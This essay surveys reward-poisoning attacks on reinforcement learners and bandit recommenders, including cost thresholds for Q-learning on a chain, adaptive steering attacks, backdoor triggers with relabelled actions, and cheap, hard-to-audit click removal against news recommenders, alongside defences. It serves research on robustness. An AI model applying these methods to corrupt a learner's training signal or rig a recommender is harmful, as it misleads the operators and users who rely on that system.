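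Take a target of playing rock, paper and scissors with a probability of one third each. The value of a mixture is the average of the values of the actions in it. A mixture can be optimal only if all its actions are equally good, and then playing rock every time is optimal too. An attacker can make the random policy tie for best but can't make it win. (Chat models are an exception of sorts, because their training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities, which changes what is optimal.)

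*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a rule that covers this case and many others. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies, deterministic and stochastic, that keep to the lists. To prove one direction, a reward of 0 for actions on the list and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. For the other direction, all optimal policies share the same Q-values, so the lists are the actions with the highest Q-value in each state.

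The instruction "always go in the same direction" fails this test. On a grid, four deterministic policies satisfy the instruction: always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so a policy that moves at random is also optimal. The same problem occurs in the two-state machine, where any reward that makes both "always stay" and "always move" optimal also makes the other two policies optimal.

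In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study such cases more generally. They imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learner through rewards. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they prove that there are combinations of task and environment where no Markov reward expresses the task. For instance, no Markov reward can express a ranking that puts two policies with nearly the same behaviour at opposite ends.

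They also tested how common the failures are. In small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting and checked whether Markov rewards could express each set. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Markov rewards can express more sets if the acceptable policies only have to beat all the others and don't have to tie with one another.

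The check is fast. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them in a single action, and a linear program either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But they show that a version of the problem is NP-hard when rewards can take only finitely many values. They also find tasks that can be expressed with a separate reward function in each of several environments, but not with one reward function for all of them.

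Neither difficulty affects an attacker with one deterministic target, since rewards of 1 and 0 are enough in every finite MDP. I expect most attackers to be in this position. Someone who wants a robot to leave the warehouse can pick one way out, and usually does not care whether the same rewards could have allowed four. The limits on sets and rankings matter more to a designer, who may want to leave the learner some freedom. Rankings also matter when a learner is unlikely to find the optimum, which is why Skalse and Abate use them for most of their paper. They find that a single Markov reward cannot reproduce most ways of ranking policies by several objectives at once, such as judging each policy by its worst score.

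One way around the problem is to give the learner more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives an example with two states and two actions in each, where the acceptable policies use the second action in exactly one state. No single reward makes just these two policies optimal. Two rewards with thresholds can separate them from the other deterministic policies by limiting the discounted count of uses of the second action. With γ at 0.9, the count must be at least 2, which excludes never using it, and at most 8, which excludes always using it. More generally, enough thresholds can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, provided no policy outside the set behaves identically to one inside it. But this works only if the learner is built to respect thresholds, which an attacker who controls only the rewards can't arrange.

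### Adding memory

"Always go in the same direction" becomes easy to teach once the state includes the direction of the first move. Any first move gets a reward of 0, and after that the reward is 0 for repeating the first move and −1 for anything else. This reward is Markov on the enlarged state, and the optimal policies are exactly those that always go in the same direction. The feasibility proof also applies to the enlarged state, so an attacker can make any deterministic rule that uses the remembered direction uniquely optimal.

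Engineers often add memory with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office robot that must complete three sub-tasks in a fixed order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Entering the same room can earn different amounts depending on what the robot has already done, so a reward based only on the current step cannot describe the task. The reward machine records which stage the robot has reached, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as holding just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. Standard learning algorithms then work without modification.

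*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines how much memory a goal needs in general. It starts from preferences over whole histories and assumes the four standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. Those axioms guarantee a utility, a number for each history whose average matches the preferences. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the four axioms are enough, because the reward can be the change in utility at each step. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor serves as the discount.

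Giving a learner memory doesn't make a random policy uniquely optimal as long as the reward is Markov and the learner sees the whole state. In rock, paper, scissors, a learner that remembers its last move could learn to cycle through the three moves, playing each a third of the time but in a perfectly predictable order.

However, an attacker with memory can make the random policy the unique best one for a learner without memory. Full control lets the attacker base each reward on anything that came before. Suppose the attacker gives a reward of 1 whenever the learner's move differs from its previous one and 0 otherwise, and the learner can only choose fixed probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. After the first round, the learner's expected reward per round is 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃²), which is highest only when each probability is one third. A learner that adjusts its probabilities to raise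 its total reward could find this policy, but one that always takes the action with the highest Q-value could not, because it cannot represent a mixture of actions.

### Actions and states that the learner never tries

Many real datasets don't contain every state-action pair, as Ma and colleagues require, and an online learner may settle on a policy before it has tried every action in every state.

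Abel and colleagues describe an environment with a second state that the learner never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state collect the same rewards from the start, so no reward can make one better than the other. A similar problem arises if the two-state machine starts in A and learns to stay there. An attacker who wants it to stay in A but move in B can't reward any action in B, so the machine's initial behavior there doesn't change. The attacker would first have to reward the machine for visiting B, teach it to move from there, and only then reward it for staying in A.

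Whether an attacker can make a learner choose an untried action depends on the value the learner assigns to it. A common choice is to start every estimate at 0. If the machine has never moved from A, the attacker can set the reward for staying to −1, which pushes the estimate for staying below the 0 for moving. The learner then switches to moving, even though nobody has rewarded that action. With a lower starting value, the attack would still work but would need a larger penalty.

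Learners that generalise fill gaps in another way, by estimating the rewards of untried actions from those they have tried. Suppose the straight-line learner has tried only the actions at −1 and 0, and the attacker sets their rewards to 0 and 1. The line through those points gives an estimate of 2 for the action at 1. Neural networks also share parameters between situations, so rewards in one situation can change behaviour in another, though much less predictably.

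### Which limits a defender could rely on

The limits on the form of the reward give a defender very little protection, because they only block stochastic targets and certain sets of policies. A deterministic policy can do nearly everything an attacker might want from a machine. Extra memory removes some of these limits, and designers have good reasons to add it.

A restricted model is a firmer obstacle because it holds for every possible set of rewards. The defender needs to know in advance which policies the model excludes, which is practical for linear controllers. Palan and colleagues give a convex test of whether any permitted quadratic cost makes a given linear policy optimal, and they use this restriction to learn from small numbers of expert demonstrations. In one set of random examples, ordinary fitting sometimes produced a controller with infinite expected cost, while the restricted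 method never did. The experiments involved no attacker, but they show that a restricted model can exclude a whole class of bad controllers.

However, a model excludes policies because of their mathematical form, and the harmful ones may not be among those excluded. The one-dimensional controller can't learn *u* = 0.5*s*, but if the linear term is restored to its cost function, a reward of *s* − *u*² with a γ of 0.9 will teach it to move 4.5 units to the right at every step. The learner in the vehicle experiment can also easily represent a policy that drives to the wrong destination.

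Gaps in experience are the least dependable of the three if they are accidental, since exploration may close them and default values or generalisation may let an attacker exploit them. They become useful when the defender enforces them outside the learner. If the vehicle's motor cannot exceed a certain force, no reward can teach the vehicle to exceed it. Software can also block any action that has no record in the current state, whatever value the learner gives it. The attacker can still choose among the remaining actions, so the defender must be able to accept the worst policy those actions allow.

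## A Q-learner on a five-state chain: how large each reward change must be

A defender who can't keep an attacker out of the reward channel may still be able to limit how much the attacker can change each reward. Zhang and colleagues analyze how much protection such a limit gives when the attacker may add any number between −Δ and Δ to each reward the learner receives. (This Δ is not the quantity Δ(ε) in Ma and colleagues' cost bounds.) They prove that the learner ends up with the right policy whatever the attacker does if Δ is small enough, and that the attacker can force the target policy if Δ is large enough. Their proofs don't settle what happens across a wide range of values in between.

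### The chain and the learner

Zhang and colleagues' main example has five states in a row, labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and G from left to right, where G is the goal. The learner can move left or right, but moving left in state 1 leaves it in place. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1, so the last step gives 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return from walking straight to the goal is 0.9 from state 4, 0.71 from state 3, 0.539 from state 2 and 0.3851 from state 1.

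The best policy is to go right in every state. The attacker wants the same policy except in state 1, where the learner is to go left and keep hitting the wall. Hitting the wall once and then walking to the goal is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3851 = 0.2466, while going right immediately is worth 0.3851, so the gap between the two actions in state 1 is 0.1385. In the other states, the gap is between 0.29 and 0.36.

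The learner uses Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms. It doesn't estimate where actions lead, as Ma and colleagues' learner does. It keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \delta + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here *r* is the true reward, δ is the attacker's change and *s′* is the next state. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets. In the experiments, the learner starts with a table of zeros and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but one time in ten it picks an action at random to keep exploring. The attacker, who can read the whole table, chooses δ after each move.

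### Why small changes cannot move the Q-values far

We can compare the attacked learner with two hypothetical learners that go through the same steps, with the same learning rates and starting table. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other the true reward minus Δ. In the update rule, a higher reward or next-state value can only raise the new entry, so the attacked learner's entries always stay between those of the other two.

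Those two are easy to analyse because each is doing ordinary Q-learning in an MDP where every reward has moved by the same amount. Q-learning converges to the correct Q-values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. An extra Δ at every step adds up to Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ on the chain, so every entry in the attacked learner's table eventually stays within that distance of its true value. The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy, and it holds even if the attacked Q-values never converge.

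For an inferior action to overtake the best one, the best action's Q-value has to fall or the other's has to rise. Between them, the two movements can close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). This gives two thresholds:

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times \text{the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state}$$

$$\Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times \text{the largest gap between the best action and the target action in any state}$$

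If each reward change is smaller than Δ₁, the learner eventually follows the best policy in every state. Below Δ₂, the attacker can't keep the learner on the target policy, because the attack fails in at least one state, though the learner may still choose wrong actions in others. On the chain, both thresholds are 0.05 × 0.1385 = 0.0069, since the only state the attacker wants to change has the smallest gap. If the attacker wanted the learner to go left everywhere, it would also have to close the gap of 0.361 next to the goal, which would raise Δ₂ to 0.018 and leave Δ₁ unchanged.

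In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019), Huang and Zhu had already found a limit like Δ₂ for attackers who always falsify the reward for a given state and action in the same way. Their "robust region" is the set of false rewards that are too close to the true ones to produce the target policy. Zhang and colleagues' proof also covers attackers who react to what the learner has learned so far.

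### A scheme that succeeds above Δ₃

To show when an attack must succeed, Zhang and colleagues use the construction behind Ma and colleagues' upper bound. They raise each target action's true Q-value by Δ/(1 + γ), lower every other action's by the same amount, and solve for the rewards that produce these values. No reward changes by more than Δ, so the attack stays within its limit.

The target action gains 2Δ/(1 + γ) on its rivals. This is enough if Δ exceeds

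$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2} \times \text{the largest gap between the best action and the target action in any state}$$

which is 0.95 × 0.1385 = 0.132 on the chain. As in Ma and colleagues' bounds for stored data, the upper threshold is 19 times as high as the lower one.

With Δ at 0.2, the reward is about 0.035 for hitting the wall, instead of −0.1, and −0.3 for moving right out of state 1. Hitting the wall forever is worth 0.352, and walking to the goal is worth 0.280. The margin of 0.072 matches the formula 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also derive this formula when they relate this scheme to their own test for linear MDPs.

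### Between the thresholds

Huang and Zhu give an exact test for fixed false rewards. In every state, following the target policy must be worth more than taking any other action once and then returning to the target policy. On the chain, the attacker's best fixed scheme adds Δ for hitting the wall and subtracts Δ from every move to the right. Hitting the wall forever is then worth 10Δ − 1, and walking to the goal is worth 0.385 − 3.44Δ, so hitting the wall is worth more once Δ is above about 0.103.

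An attacker who wants to keep the learner on the target policy permanently can't lower this figure by reacting to the learner. Once the learner always goes left in state 1, its Q-value for going left can't stay above 10Δ − 1, and its Q-value for going right can't stay below 0.385 − 3.44Δ.

The true limit is therefore about 15 times Δ₂. The gap used to compute Δ₂ measures the value lost by hitting the wall once and then walking to the goal, but a learner that follows the target policy never reaches the goal, and the attacker has to make up for that loss too. The guarantee is even more pessimistic for a more far-sighted learner. With γ at 0.99, Δ₁ and Δ₂ fall to about 0.0005, while the change the attacker needs stays at about 0.102.

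Huang and Zhu give conditions under which an attacker who can falsify rewards in only some states can still impose any policy. On the chain, controlling the two rewards in state 1 is enough if Δ is above 0.126, which is still less than Δ₃.

Zhang and colleagues also ran attacks with Δ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. In runs of 100,000 steps, every attack had the learner following the target policy most of the time, even at 0.1, so they conclude that their thresholds for success are not tight. But 0.1 is slightly below 0.103, so I doubt that these successes would have lasted indefinitely. The learner rarely goes near state 1, so if an attacker briefly tips the Q-values there in the target's favour, they may stay that way for thousands of steps until the learner returns. A long run can therefore look like a success even if the attacker could not hold the target forever. This is still bad news for a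 defender, because a real system may be in use for only a limited time, and a temporary success could last that long.

### Slow attacks and fast ones

Successful attacks can differ greatly in speed. Over 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps each, the learner spent an average of 9,430 steps off target under Zhang and colleagues' fixed scheme with Δ at 0.2, and 30.4 steps under their fast adaptive attack with Δ at 1.

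The fixed scheme is slow because the target policy leads the learner away from the state that the attacker most needs it to visit. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, each episode starts next to the goal. Both the true policy and the target policy go right from there, so the learner reaches state 1 only through a run of random moves to the left, each with a probability of 5%. Getting from state 4 to state 3 takes 20 steps on average. Getting from 3 to 2 takes another 400, because 19 times out of 20 the learner goes back towards the goal and has to start again. Getting from 2 to 1 takes another 7,620. The learner therefore needs 8,040 steps on average to reach state 1 for the first time, so most of the 9,430 steps were probably spent getting there. One more state at the left-hand end would add about 145,000 steps. The waiting time grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and a larger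 Δ does little to shorten it as long as the false rewards stay fixed.

The adaptive attack steers the learner to state 1. It reads the Q-table and chooses δ according to the action the learner has just taken. If the attacker wants that action, δ raises its Q-value just above the others. Otherwise, δ lowers the Q-value of the action taken to just below that of the action the attacker wants.

At first, the attacker uses this to teach the learner to go left everywhere, which soon brings it to state 1. There the attacker teaches it to walk into the wall, which is the target action for that state. The attacker then works back towards the goal, replacing the temporary lesson to go left with the target action in state 2, then 3, then 4. The order matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to go right in state 2, a learner that never explored could not get past state 2 to state 1.

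An attack this fast requires large reward changes. When the learner first reaches the goal from state 4, it receives 0.9, and the attacker has to cancel all of that at once to make it prefer going left. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues found a threshold of Δ₄ = 1 for this attack in their simulations of the chain. The size of the change needed also depends on the learning rate. The experiments kept the rate at 0.9, so one false reward could replace most of a table entry. At a rate of 0.1, the attacker would need a change nine times as large to move an entry equally far in one visit.

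For the general case, suppose the attacker cares about *k* target states and is indifferent to the rest. Let *p* be the probability of a random action, *H* the maximum length of an episode and *D* the longest expected travel time between any two states when the learner takes the best route but still explores. If the limit never gets in the attacker's way, the expected number of steps off target is at most

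$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-p} + \frac{|A|}{1-p}\left(\frac{|A|}{p}\right)^{k} D$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term covers teaching and the second covers travel. The exponent *k* is there because each state already taught may send the learner the wrong way, and the learner then has to get past it by random exploration. With two actions and *p* at 0.1, each target state multiplies the travel term by 20.

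The bound is therefore useful only when target states are sparse. If *k* grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the power of 20 is at most a power of |*S*|. The whole attack then takes polynomial time in a grid world, where travel times grow with at most the square of the number of states. I expect many attackers to meet this condition, since someone who wants a vehicle to drive badly at one junction doesn't care how it drives elsewhere.

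In practice, the attack can be fast even when the condition fails. The bound allows for any order of teaching, including bad ones, whereas the attack teaches the states farthest from the start first. On chains of 3 to 12 states with Δ = 2, the number of steps off target grew only linearly under the adaptive attack but roughly exponentially under the best fixed scheme Zhang and colleagues found.

They also used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to design attacks. Starting from scratch, it never achieved all the target actions in any of four tests on two chains and a 10 × 10 grid, probably because it explored too little to find the rarely visited target states. When it adjusted the hand-made attack instead, it did better than both that attack and the version trained from scratch. It cut the time from about 30 steps to 13 on the five-state chain, and from about 1,000 to 500 on the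 grid with the harder of two targets. At Δ = 0.1 this advantage disappeared, and adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. A tight limit on each reward change can therefore slow an attack greatly even when it can't prevent it.

### Wide gaps as protection

Δ₁ grows with the smallest gap, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers choose rewards that give good actions a much higher value than bad ones.

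The easiest way to widen the gaps is to multiply every reward by ten, which raises all the thresholds tenfold and brings Δ₁ on the chain to 0.069. This helps only if the attacker's limit on reward changes stays the same, and often it won't. Huang and Zhu give the example of a drone whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who can shift the reported position by fifty metres can still do so after the designer multiplies the rewards, and each metre now changes the reward ten times as much. The limit also rises tenfold for an attacker who can change each reward by up to a tenth of its range. In both cases scaling doesn't protect the learner, because the gap stays the same relative to the attacker's limit.

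The scaling may not reach the learner. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that practical systems often normalise rewards or clip them to a narrow interval. Normalising undoes the scaling, and clipping can erase the difference between a good reward and a very good one.

A better approach is to penalize particular bad actions more heavily. If the penalty for hitting the wall were 1 instead of 0.1, the attacker would need a Δ of about 0.77, up from 0.103, to keep the learner on the original target policy. But an attacker who only wants to keep the learner away from the goal could make it move back and forth between states 1 and 2 with a Δ of 0.121. The designer therefore has to anticipate every harmful policy and make each one require a large Δ. Many gaps are also small for good reason. If a robot can pass a table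 on either side and the slower side takes only a second longer, an accurate reward will give the two routes almost equal values. Potential-based shaping can't help because it doesn't change any of the gaps.

Wide gaps also give only limited protection. An attacker who can replace any reward with any value in the permitted range can give target actions the maximum reward and all others the minimum, which works whatever the true gaps were. No design can therefore force the attacker to change a reward by more than the width of the range.

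Range limits stop some attacks when the attacker can change only some of the rewards. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who leaves the rewards of target actions alone to help keep the total change low. For some MDPs and target policies, no such attack works if all the other rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Without the range limit, there is always one that works.

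Rathbun and colleagues give an example from backdoor attacks, where the attacker can change rewards only in states that show the trigger. One action ends the episode with no reward, while the other leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With γ at 0.9, the second action is worth 9, and a false reward within the range of true rewards can raise the first action's value only to 1. Earlier attacks got around this limit by using extreme rewards. In an Atari game whose true rewards run from 0 to 1, they used rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6, which a simple range check would catch.

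Rathbun and colleagues warn that such checks may give developers a false sense of security. Their attack keeps every reward within the range but also edits the stored actions. It finds steps that led to high returns, adds the trigger and relabels the action taken there as the target action, so the learner credits the target action with returns that followed a different one. The attack succeeded every time in several environments. Limiting rewards gives little protection if the same attacker can rewrite other parts of the training data.

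Wide gaps also fail to protect the learner when the defender limits how often the attacker can act but not the size of each change. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that an attacker who alters only a small fraction of the rewards can push ordinary Q-learning's estimates arbitrarily far from the true values. In a version of their example, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives −1. If the attacker replaces one reward in a hundred with −200 for left and 200 for right, the averages change sign and the learner picks the wrong action. If the defender doubles the true rewards, the attacker can get the same result by doubling the false ones.

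They change how the learner averages rewards. It keeps past rewards for each state and action, uses half of them to set an upper and a lower cutoff, and moves any values in the other half that fall outside the cutoffs to the nearest one before taking the mean. This requires knowing roughly what fraction of the rewards the attacker can alter. Even with unlimited data, an error remains that is at most proportional to the square root of that fraction. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends the method to learners that update one table entry at a time, and proves that no algorithm can remove this kind of error entirely. Wide gaps help again here because the learner still chooses correctly in any state where the gap is more than twice the remaining error.

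## Recommenders and other continual learners: what steering costs in total

Limiting the size of each reward change doesn't limit the number of changes, which matters to an attacker who pays for fake clicks or risks discovery with every false record. For a recommender that learns from new clicks every day, that number can be surprisingly small, even though true clicks keep pushing the learner back towards its old policy. The attacker needs to change rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, and a good learner soon stops doing so.

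### Taking clicks from the competition

Suppose a news site chooses one of several articles to show each visitor, and records 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If showing an article to one visitor doesn't affect the next visitor, the problem has several actions but only one state. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The learner should mostly show the article with the best record, but it also has to try the others, since a poor record may be bad luck. The epsilon-greedy method does this by occasionally picking an article at random. Another method, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each article a bonus that shrinks as the site shows it more often, adds the bonus to the article's average, and picks the article with the highest sum.

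The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with always showing the best article. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero. Good bandit algorithms do much better than that, because their total regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*. Showing an inferior article loses a fixed amount of reward on average, so these algorithms can show each one only about log *T* times.

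Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) turn this property into an attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. Their attacker sits between the site and the learner, for instance where software matches each click to the article shown. The attacker leaves the target article's rewards alone and lowers the rewards of every other article until the target looks best. The learner then shows the other articles only about log *T* times, so the attack cost also grows as log *T*.

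The opposite method, adding clicks to the target, is far more expensive. Say 4% of visitors click on the target and 5% click on its only rival. For a UCB learner, the number of times it shows the rival is roughly 9σ² log *T* divided by the square of the margin, where σ is the noise level it assumes, 0.5 for clicks. That gives these approximate costs:

| Method | Margin | Clicks changed over 10 million visits | Clicks changed over 100 million visits |
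|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target to 6% | 0.01 | 193,000 | 1,990,000 |
| Lower the rival to 3% | 0.01 | 7,300 | 8,300 |
| Remove all the rival's clicks | 0.04 | 1,100 | 1,300 |

The last method makes the largest change per showing but the smallest in total, because with a wider margin the learner stops showing the rival sooner. It would also be hard to detect, since an auditor who checked a thousand random records out of the ten million would most likely find no false ones.

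This attack needs little manipulation, but it requires access to feedback on other people's articles. Someone who can only post fake clicks on their own article is limited to the first row of the table, and has to keep posting them for as long as the site keeps learning.

An attacker who knew every article's true click rate could calculate how much to subtract. Jun and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the rates, so it estimates them from the true rewards it observes and adds an allowance for error. Subtracting a fixed amount would work only if that amount exceeded the largest gap in click rate between the target and any other article, and guessing too high would waste effort.

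In one simulation, two actions had average rewards of 0.1 and 0, and the attacker wanted the learner to choose the worse one. An epsilon-greedy learner chose it in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. The exceptions came from exploration, because the learner picked at random with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. That adds up to fewer than ten random picks on average, and about half of those would be the target. A UCB learner chose the target in all but two of ten million rounds.

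The attack on UCB works so well because an early false reward can lower the other action's average so much that the growing bonus takes a very long time to make up for it. The attack allows false rewards far below any honest value, but a click can't be worth less than 0. Jun and colleagues leave bounded rewards to later work. In the example above, the bound gives the site little protection, because a rival with no clicks already looks worse than a target with a 4% click rate.

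If the attacker knows the number of rounds *T* in advance, the total reward corruption needed to attack UCB grows only as the square root of log *T*. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) presents an attack with the same growth rate and proves the first lower bound on this total, which shows that little improvement is possible. For ten million rounds, log *T* is about 16 and its square root about 4, so the reduction from log *T* growth is modest unless the constants also differ.

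The attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm either. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that subtracts from the reward the estimated gap between the chosen action and the target, plus an allowance for the uncertainty in both estimates. Liu and Shroff prove that this works with high probability against any bandit learner whose regret grows as log *T*, with a total change to the rewards that also grows as log *T*. In their simulations, this total was slightly larger than for Jun and colleagues' specialised attack against epsilon-greedy, and much larger against UCB.

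They also consider a site that collects clicks all day and updates its learner at night. An attacker who edits the day's file before the update can find edits that work by solving a convex problem, much as in Ma and colleagues' batch attack. In 1,000 random problems with five actions each, these edits succeeded every time against epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, which picks actions by drawing random estimates of their value from its current probability distributions.

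Liu and Shroff conclude that no good bandit algorithm can withstand such attacks. Their conclusion applies when the attacker sees the learner's choice before changing the reward and has no fixed budget. Algorithms built for corrupted rewards can do better against weaker attackers.

### From one state to many

With several states, a learner can have a reason to take a low-reward action, because it may lead to a better state. The attacker therefore has to make the whole target policy optimal. Rakhsha and colleagues show that once it is optimal, regret again limits how often the learner deviates from that policy.

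They consider a learner that maximises its average reward per step. Under the false rewards, the target policy's average exceeds that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε. (This is a margin between policies, not between Q-values.) The expected share of steps on which the learner takes a non-target action is then at most

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,T}\Big(\text{Regret}(T) + 2\,\|V\|_\infty\Big)$$

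To see why, take a policy that differs from the target in a single state *s*. It loses at least ε per step on average, but it makes the wrong choice only in *s*. If it spends a fraction μ of its time there, each wrong choice must lose at least ε/μ. The constant μ_max is the largest such fraction, so every off-target action loses at least ε/μ_max, and dividing the regret by this amount limits the number of off-target actions. The term with *V*, the largest absolute value of any state, accounts for where the learner starts and finishes.

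Suppose the regret is 50√*T* and ε is 0.1, and ignore the other constants. After a million steps the regret is 50,000, which allows up to 500,000 off-target steps, or half of all steps. After a hundred million steps the regret is 500,000, and the limit rises to five million off-target steps but falls to 5% of the total. At ten thousand steps the formula allows 50,000 off-target steps, more than the learner takes, so it gives no useful limit for short runs.

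If the attacker leaves the target actions' rewards alone, the attack cost, meaning the total change to the rewards, is at most the number of off-target steps times the largest single change. This total grows no faster than the learner's regret, so it is sublinear, meaning that the average change per step goes to zero. If the attacker also changes the target actions' rewards by any fixed amount, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, because rewards are changed even when the learner takes the target action.

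Ma and colleagues teach the two-state machine to always move by swapping its two rewards. An attacker could instead leave the reward for moving at 0 and lower the reward for staying from 1 to −1, which also gives a margin of 1. In a file with one record of each action in each state, swapping is the smaller attack, at 2 versus 2.8, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. But suppose the machine learns for a million steps and stays on 2,000 of them. Swapping changes every reward by 1, for a total of a million. Lowering only the reward for staying changes 2,000 rewards by 2 each, for a total of 4,000.

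Rakhsha and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations of the four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task, where the attacker could change both rewards and transitions. When the learner planned from a fixed model, the attack that could alter target actions needed much smaller changes than the one that left them alone. When the learner gathered its own experience, the total change made by the freer attack grew in proportion to time, while the restricted attack's total stayed small.

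The restriction also makes the attack on rewards easy to calculate. For a non-target action *a* in state *s*, the smallest sufficient reduction is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \max\!\left(0,\; Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a) - V^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the value of taking *a* once and then following the target policy, and *V* is the value of following the target policy throughout, both under the true rewards. The term μ(*s*) is the fraction of time spent in *s* by the policy that always takes *a* there. The attacker can compute each reduction separately. On the two-state machine, staying once has a value of 1 and always moving has a value of 0, so a margin of 1 requires a reduction of 2, as above.

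### Why better learners are cheaper to steer

The upper bound on the attack cost is proportional to the learner's regret, so it is lower for a more efficient learner. If the regret in the example were 5√*T* instead of 50√*T*, at most 5% of the first million steps would be off-target, rather than at most 50%. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the learner's efficiency backfiring.

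The difference can be large. The cited regret guarantee grows as √(*H*⁴*S*²*AT*) for UCRL2 and √(*H*²*SAT*) for UCBVI, where *H* is the episode length and *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 steps per episode and 100 states, the second is a hundred times smaller, and so is the corresponding ceiling on the attack cost. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual costs may differ by less. But the attacker does depend on the learner quickly finding that non-target actions give low rewards and no longer trying them.

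A learner that never stops exploring takes more tampering to steer. In experiments by Rakhsha and colleagues (2020), the average attack cost kept falling against UCRL, whose exploration fades, but levelled off against a Q-learner that explored at a constant rate. Constant exploration is still a poor defence. A learner that picks at random between two actions on one step in 1,000 keeps straying from the attacker's policy on one step in 2,000, but follows it on all the others. It also makes needless mistakes at the same rate when nobody is attacking it.

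### Attackers who start with no knowledge

An attacker must know the true rewards and transitions to calculate the reductions exactly. In one example from the 2021 paper, a seller posts fake purchases and reviews to climb a shopping site's rankings. Such a seller probably doesn't know the rewards, the transitions or the site's algorithm. The paper's attack, U2, works without this knowledge, but it requires many learners that take turns in the same environment, such as personal assistants that learn independently to serve similar users.

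U2 uses the first few learners only to gather information. Whatever they do, the attacker gives them a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so no action is better than any other. A no-regret learner must then keep trying every action, because one it had hardly tried might have an average reward slightly above a half. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and next states. It uses these records to work out a set of plausible MDPs and finds reward reductions that would make the target policy optimal in all of them. It then applies these reductions to later learners' rewards.

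Rangi and colleagues calculate that with *L* learners of *T* steps each, U2 changes rewards by a total of about *T* log *L* + *L*√*T*, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. For a thousand learners of a million steps each, this is about eight million, spread over a billion steps. Most of it comes from the coin tosses, which change rewards at every step. The method doesn't work with only a few learners, because no learners are left to attack after the exploration.

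Rangi and colleagues' own attack needs only one learner and reward changes totalling about √*T*, where *T* now counts episodes. Their attacker estimates the rewards but not the transitions, and compensates with very large penalties. Each non-target action receives a false reward so low that the target action would still be better even if it led to the lowest possible reward at every remaining step and the other action led to the highest. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has ten steps, a non-target first action must receive a reward of roughly −9. A simple check on the range of rewards would catch such penalties.

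In both attacks, the attacker knows little but can rewrite any reward. The seller who posts fake reviews also knows little but lacks that power, so these results describe an intruder in the site's data pipeline better than the seller.

Deep learners use neural networks and usually lack a proof that their regret is small. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume that an efficient algorithm takes actions close to the best ones most of the time. Their attack subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the learner's action and the target action, up to a maximum of Δ. If the actions are steering angles, missing the target by half the full range lowers the reward by Δ/2. If they are separate actions such as "left" and "right", the penalty is zero for the target action and Δ for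 any other. The attacker needs only a copy of the target policy and enough computing power to run it.

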